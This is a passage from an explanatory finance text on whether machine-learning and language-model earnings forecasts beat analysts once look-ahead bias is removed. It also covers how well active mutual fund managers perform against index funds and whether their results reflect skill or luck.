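Most of the historical tests ranked companies by one or two accounting measures. *Machine learning* programs, such as Chauhan and colleagues' neural networks, can combine dozens. Those networks predicted profits better, but investing on their forecasts earned only a small part of what perfect foresight would have. Other researchers have tested more directly whether more accurate forecasts earn higher returns, and the best-known result suggesting that they do did not hold up when its data were checked.

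### A random forest against the analysts

In *Man versus Machine Learning* (2023), van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira tried to predict which companies' profits analysts were overestimating, and by how much. They used a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

A decision tree sorts companies with a series of yes-or-no questions, then predicts for each company the average result of past companies with the same answers. In the paper's example, the first question is whether a company's last earnings per share were above a certain threshold. If the tree stopped there, it would predict $0.73 a share for companies above the threshold and $0.06 for the rest. Further questions divide these groups again, up to seven times. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in its data, so the researchers built 2,000 trees, trained each on a random 1% of the data, and averaged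 their predictions.

The trees could use a company's past earnings, its share price, 67 financial ratios, four measures of the economy, and analysts' own forecasts. The analysts' forecasts were the most useful of these, so the forest worked partly by correcting them. The table shows the published results for 1986 to 2019, with earnings in dollars per share. The last column shows how much lower the forest's average squared error was than the analysts'.

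| Forecast horizon | Actual earnings | Analysts' forecast | Random forest's forecast | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.291 | 0.319 | 0.290 | 6% |
| Three quarters | 0.341 | 0.413 | 0.343 | 8% |
| One year | 1.167 | 1.320 | 1.194 | 2% |
| Two years | 1.387 | 1.771 | 1.384 | 6% |

Analysts were too optimistic at every horizon, and their two-year forecasts were 28% too high on average. The forest removed nearly all of this optimism, but its errors on individual companies were only slightly smaller than the analysts'. At two years, subtracting 38 cents from every analyst's forecast would have reduced the squared error by about 7%, more than the forest did, although nobody could have known the right amount in advance.

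Van Binsbergen and colleagues measured how far analysts' earnings forecasts exceeded the forest's, as a percentage of the share price. If analysts expect a $50 share to earn $3.00 and the forest expects $2.60, the gap is 0.8%. Each month they averaged this gap across forecast horizons and used it to sort shares into five groups. The group on which analysts looked least optimistic returned 1.32% a month, and the group on which they looked most optimistic lost 0.14% a month.

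Buying the first group and selling the second short therefore earned 1.46% a month before trading costs. The shares sold short moved more with the market, so their required return was higher, and adjusting for risk made the strategy's return higher still. Its alpha against Fama and French's five-factor model (market, size, value, profitability and investment) was 1.54% a month, or about 20% a year, with a t-statistic of 5.84.

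This return was about twice that of Lan and colleagues' imaginary investor, who knew every company's profit news for the coming year and earned 9.2% over the year after adjusting for risk. The two strategies differ in many ways, including how often they trade, but it is surprising that forecasts only slightly more accurate than the analysts' earned so much more than perfect knowledge of the year's profits.

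Van Binsbergen and colleagues also thought their results looked large. They repeated the test using the profits that companies later reported instead of the random forest's forecasts, and the returns were many times larger. That is somewhat reassuring, because their own returns were far below what perfect foresight would earn. But it also means that a little future information in a strategy's data would be enough to produce large returns.

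### Where the alpha came from

Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, attribute the difference between van Binsbergen and colleagues' result and earlier, more modest ones to look-ahead bias, and report that removing the bias eliminates the alpha. They tried other machine-learning models and combinations of them, but none restored it. Simple linear models forecast profits as accurately as the machine-learning models and earned more from trading. Van Binsbergen and colleagues had posted a corrigendum to their paper in January 2025.

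If future information entered the forecasts, it most likely came through the training data. The random forest learns from examples that pair the analyst forecasts, accounts and prices from a past month with what the company went on to earn. Van Binsbergen and colleagues trained it on the most recent year of data for forecasts up to a year ahead, and on the most recent two years for two-year forecasts. At the time of the forecast, companies would not yet have earned many of the profits needed for such recent examples.

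Suppose a researcher trains a random forest in June 2005 on the previous 12 months of data. A forecast that analysts made in September 2004 about 2004 profits is safe to use, because the company reported those profits early in 2005. A forecast from May 2005 about 2005 profits is not, because the company won't report them until early 2006. But a database compiled years later lists the actual profits in the same row as the forecast. If the program selects rows by the date of the forecast instead of the date of the announcement, it trains on 2005 profits and is then tested on predicting those same profits.

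A forest like this one would not memorise each company's profit, since seven rounds of questions sort companies into at most 128 groups and each prediction is a group average. It could still learn which kinds of company were about to disappoint in 2005, which no investor knew at the time. That would explain how a small improvement in accuracy could come with a huge return. Other investors may already have used the public facts behind an honest improvement, but information leaked from the future can't be in the price, so even a little of it is valuable.

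Later knowledge can also get into a backtest through the choice of measures. A 2008 study found that companies whose assets grow quickly tend to have low returns afterwards. If that study leads a researcher to include asset growth in a model trained on 1990s data, the model uses something investors in the 1990s did not know, even if every figure is correctly dated. Van Binsbergen and colleagues made this criticism of earlier linear forecasts, and reported that most of the returns those forecasts seemed to predict had disappeared after the 2000s.

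### More accurate than whom?

Without the leak, machines can still predict profits better than analysts. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (Frank, Gao and Yang, 2025), which builds on Zhang and colleagues' methods, found that machine forecasts had 7% lower squared error than analysts' forecasts between 1986 and 2019. But a strategy that traded on the difference earned no alpha.

*Expectations Matter*, a study by Campbell and colleagues in *Management Science*, tested many ways of building a machine forecast, and 80% of them failed to beat analysts. The most accurate one consistently beat analysts by correcting their predictable mistakes, which were largely related to their earlier errors. For example, if analysts have overestimated a company's profits several times in a row, the program can adjust for this in their next forecast.

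Picking the best of many programs after seeing the results is also a mild form of look-ahead bias. Campbell and colleagues found that the same choices worked best throughout the period, which makes it more likely that someone could have identified them at the time.

They also found that investors' expectations "largely (but not fully)" matched the most accurate machine forecast. This explains how an accurate forecast can fail to earn a return. Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $3.00 a share, the machine forecasts $2.80, and the company reports $2.80. The company has missed the analysts' forecast by 20 cents, and the machine was exactly right. But if investors had expected $2.82, they learn almost nothing from the report and the price barely moves. Someone who sold the shares short because the machine's forecast was lower than the analysts' was betting against a forecast that the share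 price didn't reflect.

Trading on the small remaining difference between investors' expectations and the machine's forecasts could still be profitable. Campbell and colleagues found that the machine's advantage over analysts had narrowed in recent years but was still substantial for small companies. Drift also lasted longest in these companies, but their shares are expensive to trade.

Frank and colleagues found a bigger change, with analysts' forecasts becoming more accurate than the machines' after 2013. They attribute this to analysts adopting machine learning, which a free software library called scikit-learn had made much easier from about 2012. They looked up the education of 858 analysts and classed 173 as technical because they had degrees in subjects such as statistics or computer science. After 2013 the technical analysts' forecasts changed sharply, in the way machine learning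 would change them, while the other analysts' forecasts changed only modestly.

The change was towards what economists call overreaction, in which raised forecasts tend to be too high. Bordalo and colleagues explained analysts' overreaction by the psychology of judging likelihood. But Frank and colleagues found that machine forecasts two years ahead overreacted strongly, although machines don't share that psychology. Predictable forecast errors are therefore weaker evidence of human bias than they seem. Frank and colleagues explain the overreaction with a mathematical model in which a forecaster looks only at the latest signal about a company. A forecaster who combined it properly with earlier signals would not overreact, so the machines may just be missing something. The finding doesn't weaken the evidence from returns, since shares with high growth forecasts did earn disappointing returns.

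Machines and people also seem to be good at different things. *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2021) describes an AI analyst that read company reports, industry trends and economic data and predicted share returns better than most human analysts. The AI did best where information was plentiful and easy to interpret, and people did best with companies that were in financial distress or had many intangible assets, such as brands and patents. Combining AI and human forecasts greatly reduced extreme errors. A forecaster can predict returns better than most analysts and still not earn an excess return.

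### Language models that remember

A *large language model*, such as those behind ChatGPT, learns by predicting the next word in a very large collection of text. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024), in *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 companies' balance sheets and income statements with the names removed and the years replaced by labels. They asked it to reason through the figures as an analyst would and predict whether profits would rise or fall the next year. Ou and Penman had given their statistical procedure the same task in 1989.

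GPT-4's earnings predictions were right about 60% of the time, compared with about 53% for analysts, who could read anything about the company. The model did about as well as a neural network trained specifically for the task. Portfolios based on GPT-4's predictions had higher alphas and Sharpe ratios than those based on the other models.

The researchers removed the names because a language model's training data may include what happened next. For example, current models have been trained on thousands of articles about the crash that followed March 2000. Asking one to pretend that it is still March 2000 and judge whether Cisco is a good investment doesn't remove the influence of those articles. In a backtest, its answers could reflect both skill at reading accounts and memory of the results.

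Even a little memory can make a mediocre forecaster look good. Suppose a model can correctly predict the direction of profits 52% of the time by skill, but also remembers the outcome for one company in five. In a backtest it will be right about 62% of the time (all of the remembered fifth, and 52% of the rest). An investor who chooses it for that result will get only 52% accuracy in real trading, because the model can't remember profits that nobody has reported yet.

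Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev tested for this by asking GPT-4 to guess the company and year from the anonymous accounts, and it rarely could. This is good evidence that it wasn't recalling the companies' actual results, but weaker evidence against a vaguer kind of memory. A model may have learned from text written later that companies with a certain pattern of debts and profits tended to do badly, without linking that pattern to any named company.

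*Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) uses transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss their results with analysts, to predict what analysts will forecast next. The study removes every number and date before a program converts the transcripts into data, so the text contains no direct clue to later events. But a transcript with no numbers can still mention a famous product, and the program may have been trained on text written after the call.

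Another approach is to measure how much the model remembers. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests the language model Llama 3.3 on predicting the next day's share return from a news headline and companies' investment spending from earnings calls. For the first task, it also prompts the model to say which way the share moved on a given date, without showing it the headline. The model should have no basis for an answer except memory, so the total probability it puts on "up" and "down" indicates how confident it is in its memory. If its forecasts are more accurate where this probability is higher, memory is probably helping.

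The cleanest test uses only events from after the model's training data ends, but such periods are short. In the investment task, the study's later test period runs from the third quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024, only three quarters compared with 15 years in the main sample. Thousands of companies report each quarter, but they share the same economy, so results from three quarters may be weak evidence of how the model would do in a recession. The training data for each new model also usually covers the period that researchers used to test the last one.

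### What investors had already worked out

Conventional programs trained only on earlier years don't have this problem. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) uses two of them to study what information prices contain. The data cover 58,807 forecasts for 4,183 American companies from 2018 to 2025. Each program predicted a company's next quarterly earnings surprise, a standardized measure of how reported earnings compare with analysts' forecasts. The simpler program used 14 accounting and market measures. The other used 54, going further back in time, and could learn more complicated patterns.

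The richer program's squared error was about 3% lower than the simple program's. Shimao then gave both programs the company's current share price, market value and latest monthly return. This reduced the simple program's error by 0.60% and the richer program's by only 0.14%, too little to distinguish from zero. The price apparently already contained part of what the richer program had worked out from old accounts, so it helped the simple program more. By Shimao's measure, adding the price closed about 15% of the gap between the two programs.

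Shimao then looked at what happened to share prices when the companies announced their results, using 55,740 announcements and returns over two days, compared with the market. Each surprise had a part that the richer program failed to predict, and an extra part that it predicted and the simple one did not. One unit of the unpredicted part moved the share price by about 0.43%, and one unit of the extra predicted part moved it by about 0.12%. (These are the coefficients of 0.0043 and 0.0012 in the paper.)

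Partly efficient prices would produce this result. If investors had relied entirely on analysts' forecasts, both parts of the surprise would have been equally new to them, and both should have moved the price by 0.43%. If they had already worked out everything the richer program could, the predicted part would not have moved the price. The 0.12% figure would result if investors had anticipated a little over 70% of the predicted part, though the data are compatible with anything from about 40% to all of it.

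This reading assumes that both parts matter equally to a company's value, which may be wrong. Suppose a company beats analysts' forecasts because of a one-off tax refund that the richer program predicted. The refund adds little to the value of the share, so the price would hardly move even if the refund surprised investors.

Shimao tested how long the predicted surprises lasted. Companies for which the richer program predicted better surprises than the simple one were still beating analysts' forecasts by more than other companies four announcements later. But once Shimao allowed for each company's usual record, the relation disappeared within two announcements and had reversed by the fourth. So the richer program seems largely to have identified companies that regularly beat their forecasts. Investors could easily have noticed this pattern, which supports the view that prices already reflected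 it. The reversal supports the other view, because a temporary improvement in profits is worth less than a lasting one.

Shimao found no detectable price movement in the direction of the richer program's predictions between the forecast and the announcement, typically about five weeks of trading. Shimao leaves open whether the price already reflected the information when the program made its forecast or the information never mattered much. The first explanation is plausible because all the information came from public records.

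Either way, someone trading on the richer program would earn only the price movement that goes with the predicted part, 0.12% per unit before trading costs, which is statistically hard to tell from zero. Prices moved most with the part the program couldn't predict.

Shimao also tested language models on 50 sets of anonymous company accounts from 2017 to 2021. GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol each predicted the next earnings surprise after reading an invented research note, either favourable or unfavourable. When the models could also see the company's past share returns, the newer one changed its forecast about 6% less in response to the note. In theory, a forecaster who has learned more from public data should rely less on a private tip.

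But a model that recognised the period and remembered what happened next would also rely less on the tip. Past returns make the period easier to recognise, because a sequence that includes the crash of March 2020 is easy to date. In an earlier trial, Shimao kept the market-wide movements in the returns but replaced the company's own part with another company's, and most of the difference between the two models remained. Shimao takes this to mean that the models may have been using information about the whole market, which could include the date.

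### When everyone has the better model

The data don't show which investors were using AI, so Shimao simulated a market to study what happens as better forecasting programs spread. In the simulation, traders buy and sell an asset that makes a single payment. Each trader receives a private clue about the payment and uses a neural network to analyse public data. Their combined trades set the price. Some traders have a small network, and Shimao varied how many of them upgraded to a larger one.

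When nobody else had upgraded, moving to the larger network was worth 0.0213 to a trader, in the model's units. When everyone in the group had upgraded, it was worth 0.0119, a fall of 44%. (The group made up 55% of the market.) A version that Shimao could solve mathematically had a larger fall, from 0.0233 to 0.0102. In that version, the gain has a simple formula:

value of a better model = (1 ÷ dislike of risk) × what its extra analysis adds to the price, the trader's clue and basic analysis

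The gain shrinks for the same reason as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. Traders who act on their analysis move the price towards their conclusions, so another trader using the same analysis gains less. Here, though, everyone has the information, and traders pay instead for the ability to interpret it.

A better model will spread only so far, because its value falls as more funds use it. Suppose an upgrade costs a fund $700,000 a year and would add $1 million a year to its returns if no other fund had it. If the gain falls steadily as other funds upgrade, and is 44% lower once they all have, it will equal the cost when about two thirds of them have upgraded. After that, another fund that upgrades loses money on it, even though its forecasts improve. Before then, early adopters gain more than the upgrade costs, which may be why funds hurry to buy new forecasting tools.

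The simulation also suggests that better forecasts can leave less private information in prices, because a trader with a strong model relies less on what she alone knows. In one of Shimao's calculations, the precision with which prices revealed private news fell by about 16% after traders adopted the better model and everyone retrained. But prices became more useful to people who couldn't do the analysis themselves. In the neural-network market, seeing the price improved a simple forecaster's predictions by 12.4% more than before, and a sophisticated forecaster's by 6.8% less.

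The 44% comes from three training runs in an invented market where every asset lasts one period, so it is not an estimate for real shares. The direction of the change seems more reliable than the size. It held when Shimao trained the networks for longer, let the asset's risk vary, or made the payment depend on something the private clues did not cover. Even when everyone in the group used the larger network, upgrading was worth more than half what it had been worth to the first trader.

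## Track records: professional investors

Fund managers are among the most likely buyers of better forecasts, and many of them have to publish their results. An *active* fund picks the shares its manager expects to do well. A *passive* fund, or index fund, holds every share in an index in proportion to its market value, without using forecasts. The difference between their returns should help show what the managers' forecasts are worth, though part of that difference follows from arithmetic alone.

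### Sharpe's arithmetic

Suppose all the shares in a market are worth $100 billion and return 10% in a year, a gain of $10 billion. Passive investors own $40 billion of them, spread across every share in proportion, so they gain $4 billion. Active investors own the other $60 billion and gain the remaining $6 billion, which is also 10%. If passive investors pay 0.05% in costs and active investors pay 1%, passive investors keep 9.95% and active investors keep 9%.

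The economist William Sharpe explained in *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991) that the average actively managed dollar earns the same as the average passively managed dollar before costs, and less after costs. Some active investors can still do very well, but if the market returns 10% before costs and half of the actively managed money earns 12%, the other half has to earn 8%.

Active investors as a group would earn the market return before costs even if every price were wrong, so their poor average record is not in itself evidence of efficiency. Mutual funds, which pool the savings of many people, are only part of that group, which also includes amateurs and hedge funds. Mutual funds could together beat the market if the other active investors trailed it, so their record is worth testing. According to *The Efficient Market Hypothesis*, active funds should match passive ones before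 expenses if prices reflect all information. Under Jensen's weaker definition, which allows for the cost of research, they should match them after expenses.

Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objects that Sharpe's equality holds only if the set of shares never changes. Companies issue shares and buy them back, and indexes replace their members, so passive investors must trade too. Suppose active investors buy shares in a newly listed company at $20, and index funds buy them at $22 when the company joins the index. The active investors have made 10% that the passive ones missed. Pedersen concludes that active managers can be worth positive fees as a group. His work with AQR gives him an interest in that conclusion, but the logic is sound, though how much such trades are worth remains an open question.

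### Counting the funds that trail

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which compiles the S&P 500, has published a scorecard of active funds since 2002. The table shows the percentage of American funds that did worse than the S&P index for companies of their size. The newest figures come from *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026), the 2025 figures from *Active managers stumble again in 2025 as large caps dominate* (InvestmentNews, 2026), and the ten-year figures from *SPIVA® Institutional Scorecard* (Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty).

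| Funds investing in | First half of 2026 | 2025 | Ten years to 2025, after fees | Ten years to 2025, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 67% | 79% | 86% | 78% |
| Medium-sized companies | 74% | 55% | 81% | 63% |
| Small companies | 69% | 41% | 76% | 56% |

The short-run figures depend heavily on which kind of company is doing well. In 2025 the S&P 500 returned 18% and the small-company index 6%, so a small-company fund could beat its benchmark by owning a few larger companies. In the first half of 2026 the small-company index rose 24% and the S&P 500 10%, and the proportion of small-company funds that trailed their benchmark rose from 41% to 69%. This was presumably not because their managers had become worse at forecasting.

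Long-run results are worse and vary less than short-run results. Swedroe's *Active Management's Persistent Failure* reports that 95% of American share funds trailed the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small companies, over the 20 years to 2025. Only 47.3% of the funds survived the period. The average fund trailed by about 2.6 percentage points a year, or 1.5 points when funds are weighted by size. Pension funds and other institutions can negotiate lower fees but did little better. Over ten years, 87% of their large-company accounts trailed after fees and 82% before fees.

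The failure rate should rise with time even if no manager has any skill and none gets worse. A fund that costs 1% a year, has no forecasting ability, and typically differs from its index by 5 percentage points in a given year will trail the index in about 58% of single years, 74% of ten-year periods and 81% of 20-year periods, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out over time while costs accumulate. *Mutual Fund Performance at Long Horizons* found the same pattern in 30 years of actual returns. A high failure rate therefore shows that skill rarely exceeds costs, but it doesn't show that managers have no skill.

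Sharpe's arithmetic is about dollars and the scorecard counts funds, so the finding that 78% of large-company funds trailed even before fees does not contradict him. *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026) reports that 82.5% of the large-company funds that mix growth and value stocks trailed the S&P 500 in 2025. Their average return was 14.3%. Weighted by size, which gives the return on the average dollar, it was 19.7%, almost two points more than the index.

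Three finance professors, Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley, criticized S&P's method in May 2026. They weighted funds by size, compared them with real index funds instead of a costless index, and judged closed funds on their returns up to closing, whereas S&P counts every closed fund as a failure. By their figures, 43% of the money in American share funds beat its benchmark over the five years to 2024, while S&P had reported that 15% of funds did, according to the Investment Adviser Association's *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (2026). That association's council of active managers supported the study. Powell, who works for a firm that recommends index funds, accepts the change of benchmark but not the treatment of closed funds, because their investors have to move their money and may choose badly. His objection is a good one when measuring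 savers' results, but it matters less for judging forecasts, because a manager's record at a fund ends when the fund closes.

Even by the critics' figures, 55% of the money in active funds trailed over 20 years, Powell reports. Morningstar, a research firm that also compares active funds with real index funds, found that only 5% of active funds that invest in large growth companies survived and beat their passive rivals over ten years, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive*.

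### Luck or skill?

If some managers forecast better than others, the winners should tend to keep winning. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, reports that 4.5% of the large-company funds in the top half in 2021 stayed there in each of the next four years. If the rankings were random, 6.25% would have. S&P treats this as evidence of luck. But of the funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there through 2025, about twice the 25% expected by chance.

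Neither number is strong evidence about skill. The ranking mixes growth funds with value funds, and most of the decline in the five-year test came in a single year. Of the 2021 winners, 59% were still in the top half in 2022 but only 7% after 2023, which seems to reflect a change in the kind of company that was doing well. The shortfall against chance is about six funds out of 334, too few to mean anything.

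In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010), Fama and French studied more than 3,000 American share funds between January 1984 and September 2006. They estimated each fund's alpha, adjusted for the market, size and value factors, and the alpha's t-statistic. Among 3,000 funds with no skill, about 70 would have a t-statistic above 2 by luck. To judge whether a list of impressive funds shows skill, one must therefore know how many funds would be on it by luck alone.

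To find out, they subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns, which created imaginary funds that moved like the real ones but had a true alpha of zero. They then drew 273 months at random, with repeats, using the same months for every fund so that funds that rose and fell together still did. They recalculated the t-statistics, then repeated the draw and the calculation 10,000 times. The simulations showed how widely the t-statistics would vary if every manager had just enough skill to cover the fund's costs.

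Real investors did worse than that. The fund at the tenth percentile had a t-statistic of about −2.3 after costs, while luck would have produced about −1.3. Most of the better funds also fell short of the simulated ones, and only the top few percent matched them. The funds' combined portfolio was very close to the whole market. It earned about the market return before expenses and roughly 1% a year less after them, much as Sharpe's arithmetic would imply if mutual funds were typical active investors.

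When Fama and French added expenses back to fund returns, the best and worst results were more extreme than luck could explain, so some managers had skill and others had negative skill. The spread was about what one would expect if true alphas before expenses averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 1.25% a year. About one fund in six would then have a true alpha above 1.25%, roughly enough to cover a typical fund's fees.

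The method may underestimate managers' skill. In 2022 the finance researchers Campbell Harvey and Yan Liu showed that it tends to miss skill even when some funds have a lot of it, because its random draws include too few months for funds with short histories. They also found that a rival method from 2006, which had detected more skill, detects skill too easily.

### What funds buy before earnings announcements

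A fund's return mixes the manager's forecasts with fees, style and luck. In *Can Mutual Fund Managers Pick Stocks?* (2010), Baker, Litov and colleagues isolated the forecasts by looking only at the days when companies report their profits. If managers know something about profits that prices don't yet contain, the shares they have recently bought should do better at the next earnings announcement than the shares they have recently sold. This comparison directly tests whether professionals forecast companies' results better than the market does.

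American funds must regularly report their shareholdings to the SEC. Baker and colleagues compared 110,236 of these reports from 1980 to 2005 with each fund's previous report, to see which holdings had become a larger or smaller part of the portfolio. They then measured each share's return from the day before the company's next earnings announcement to the day after, and subtracted the average announcement return of companies with similar size, book-to-price ratio and recent share performance. An unmeasured risk is unlikely to explain the result, because the period is so short and the study compares buys with sells.

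The table adds up the figures for a year's four earnings announcements. The last row shows the earnings surprise for 1984 to 2005, which is the difference between actual earnings and analysts' consensus forecast, as a percentage of the share price.

| | Bought | Sold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on holdings increased or reduced, against similar companies | +0.16% | −0.19% | 0.34% |
| Return on holdings newly opened or closed completely, against similar companies | +0.21% | −0.26% | 0.44% |
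| Earnings surprise on holdings increased or reduced | −0.22% | −0.83% | 0.61% |

The first gap is about 0.09% per announcement, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The second row is the cleaner test, because a holding can become a larger part of a portfolio just by rising in price, while opening or closing a position is a decision by the fund. The surprises were negative on average because analysts were too optimistic, but in all 22 years the shares that funds were buying had better surprises than those they were selling.

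So the average manager could forecast profits a little, and prices did not yet reflect those forecasts. The advantage was small. Funds' fees and other expenses averaged 1.27% a year, and the gap applied only to shares they had traded. Across all the shares they held, returns at announcements beat those of similar companies by only 0.04% a year, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Still, announcements were an important part of whatever skill managers had. They take up 12 of the year's 250 or so trading days, but accounted for between 18% and 51% of the extra return that bought shares earned over sold ones, depending on the measure.

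Share prices seem to have already reflected more than half of what the managers knew and the analysts had missed. In the study of stolen press releases, a surprise worth 1% of the share price moved the price by about 1.4%. At that rate, a 0.61% advantage in surprises should have earned about 0.85%, but the raw gap in returns was 0.38%. The periods and methods differ, so this is only a rough guide.

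Some of the advantage may not have come from forecasting. In October 2000 the SEC banned companies from giving favoured investors important news before everyone else. The gap in returns was 0.49% a year before 2001 and −0.24% afterwards. Baker and colleagues think the rule may have reduced the managers' advantage. The yearly figures make this less clear, because the gap did not turn negative until 2003, and five years is a short period. Baker and colleagues also checked whether analysts were tipping off the funds about recommendation changes, and found that the results held for shares whose recommendations had not changed.

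The last three years of the data, 2003 to 2005, are a small example of correct forecasts that earned nothing. The shares that funds bought still had better earnings surprises than the shares they sold, but lower returns when the earnings came out.

### Skill that investors never receive

According to the evidence so far, some managers have skill but their investors rarely benefit. In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004), the economists Jonathan Berk and Richard Green argued that this is what to expect when investors are sensible.

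Their argument assumes that a manager has a limited number of good ideas. With more money, she has to buy more of her best shares, which pushes up their prices, or move on to her second-best ideas. Suppose she can beat the market by 3% a year on a very small sum, each extra $1 billion lowers that margin by one percentage point, and her fee is 1%.

| Size of fund | Excess return before the fee | Excess return to investors | Yearly gain from the market |
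|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 2.5% | 1.5% | $12.5 million |
| $1 billion | 2% | 1% | $20 million |
| $2 billion | 1% | 0% | $20 million |
| $3 billion | 0% | −1% | $0 |

At $1 billion the fund's expected excess return after the fee is positive, so investors add money. They stop at $2 billion, when that return reaches zero. The manager still makes $20 million a year at the expense of other investors in the market, but she collects all of it in fees. Inflows lower the expected return on a good fund just as a rising share price lowers the expected return on a good company, so later investors can expect only the required return.

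Investors have to infer a manager's skill from her results. If a good year persuades them that her starting advantage is 4% instead of 3%, they add money until the fund reaches $3 billion and its expected excess return to investors is zero again. Investors therefore chase past performance, and the performance doesn't last, even though nobody has made a mistake. In such a world, S&P's test would find no persistence even if every manager were skilled. The argument complements Grossman and Stiglitz's model, in which informed traders' profits only cover the cost of their information.

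If Berk and Green are right, a fund's percentage return is a poor measure of skill. Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, one of the economists behind the random-forest study, proposed another in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, published in 2015:

value added = size of the fund × (return before fees − return on the closest mix of index funds)

In the table, the manager adds $20 million whether she manages $1 billion or $2 billion, although her return before the fee is half as high at the larger size. Using data from 1962 to 2011 and Vanguard index funds as the alternative, Berk and van Binsbergen found that the average fund added about $3.2 million a year in 2000 dollars. More than half of the funds subtracted value, so the positive average came from a minority of large, successful funds. Differences between funds persisted for as long as ten years, which luck would not produce.

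Fama and French had already objected that if investors moved their money as Berk and Green describe, they would earn about the market return after fees, but in aggregate they earned roughly 1% less. Berk and van Binsbergen reply that the factor portfolios in such tests ignore trading costs, and that investors' excess return was close to zero when compared with index funds they could have bought. Their sample also includes funds that own foreign shares. But the answer depends heavily on the benchmark, which is another case of the joint-hypothesis problem. And if the total for mutual funds is positive, other active investors must still have lost the same amount.

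Researchers are also uncertain how fast a manager's advantage shrinks as her fund grows. In 2015 Lubos Pastor, Robert Stambaugh and Lucian Taylor found that funds did worse as the whole active industry grew. Their estimates also suggested that a fund did worse as it grew itself, but after they corrected for statistical bias, this effect was too small to distinguish from zero. If the effect is small, investors have less reason to stop adding money at $2 billion, and the theory does not easily explain why skilled managers' investors do not earn more.

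Measuring skill in dollars also gives great weight to fund size, and the best forecasters don't always manage the most money. A $10 billion fund that beats its benchmark by 0.1% in a year adds $10 million, while a $50 million fund that beats its benchmark by 4% adds $2 million. Berk and van Binsbergen would call the first manager more skilled because she took more money from the market. But her fund may have grown through advertising or because savers were slow to leave, and luck can easily account for a 0.1% difference in one year.
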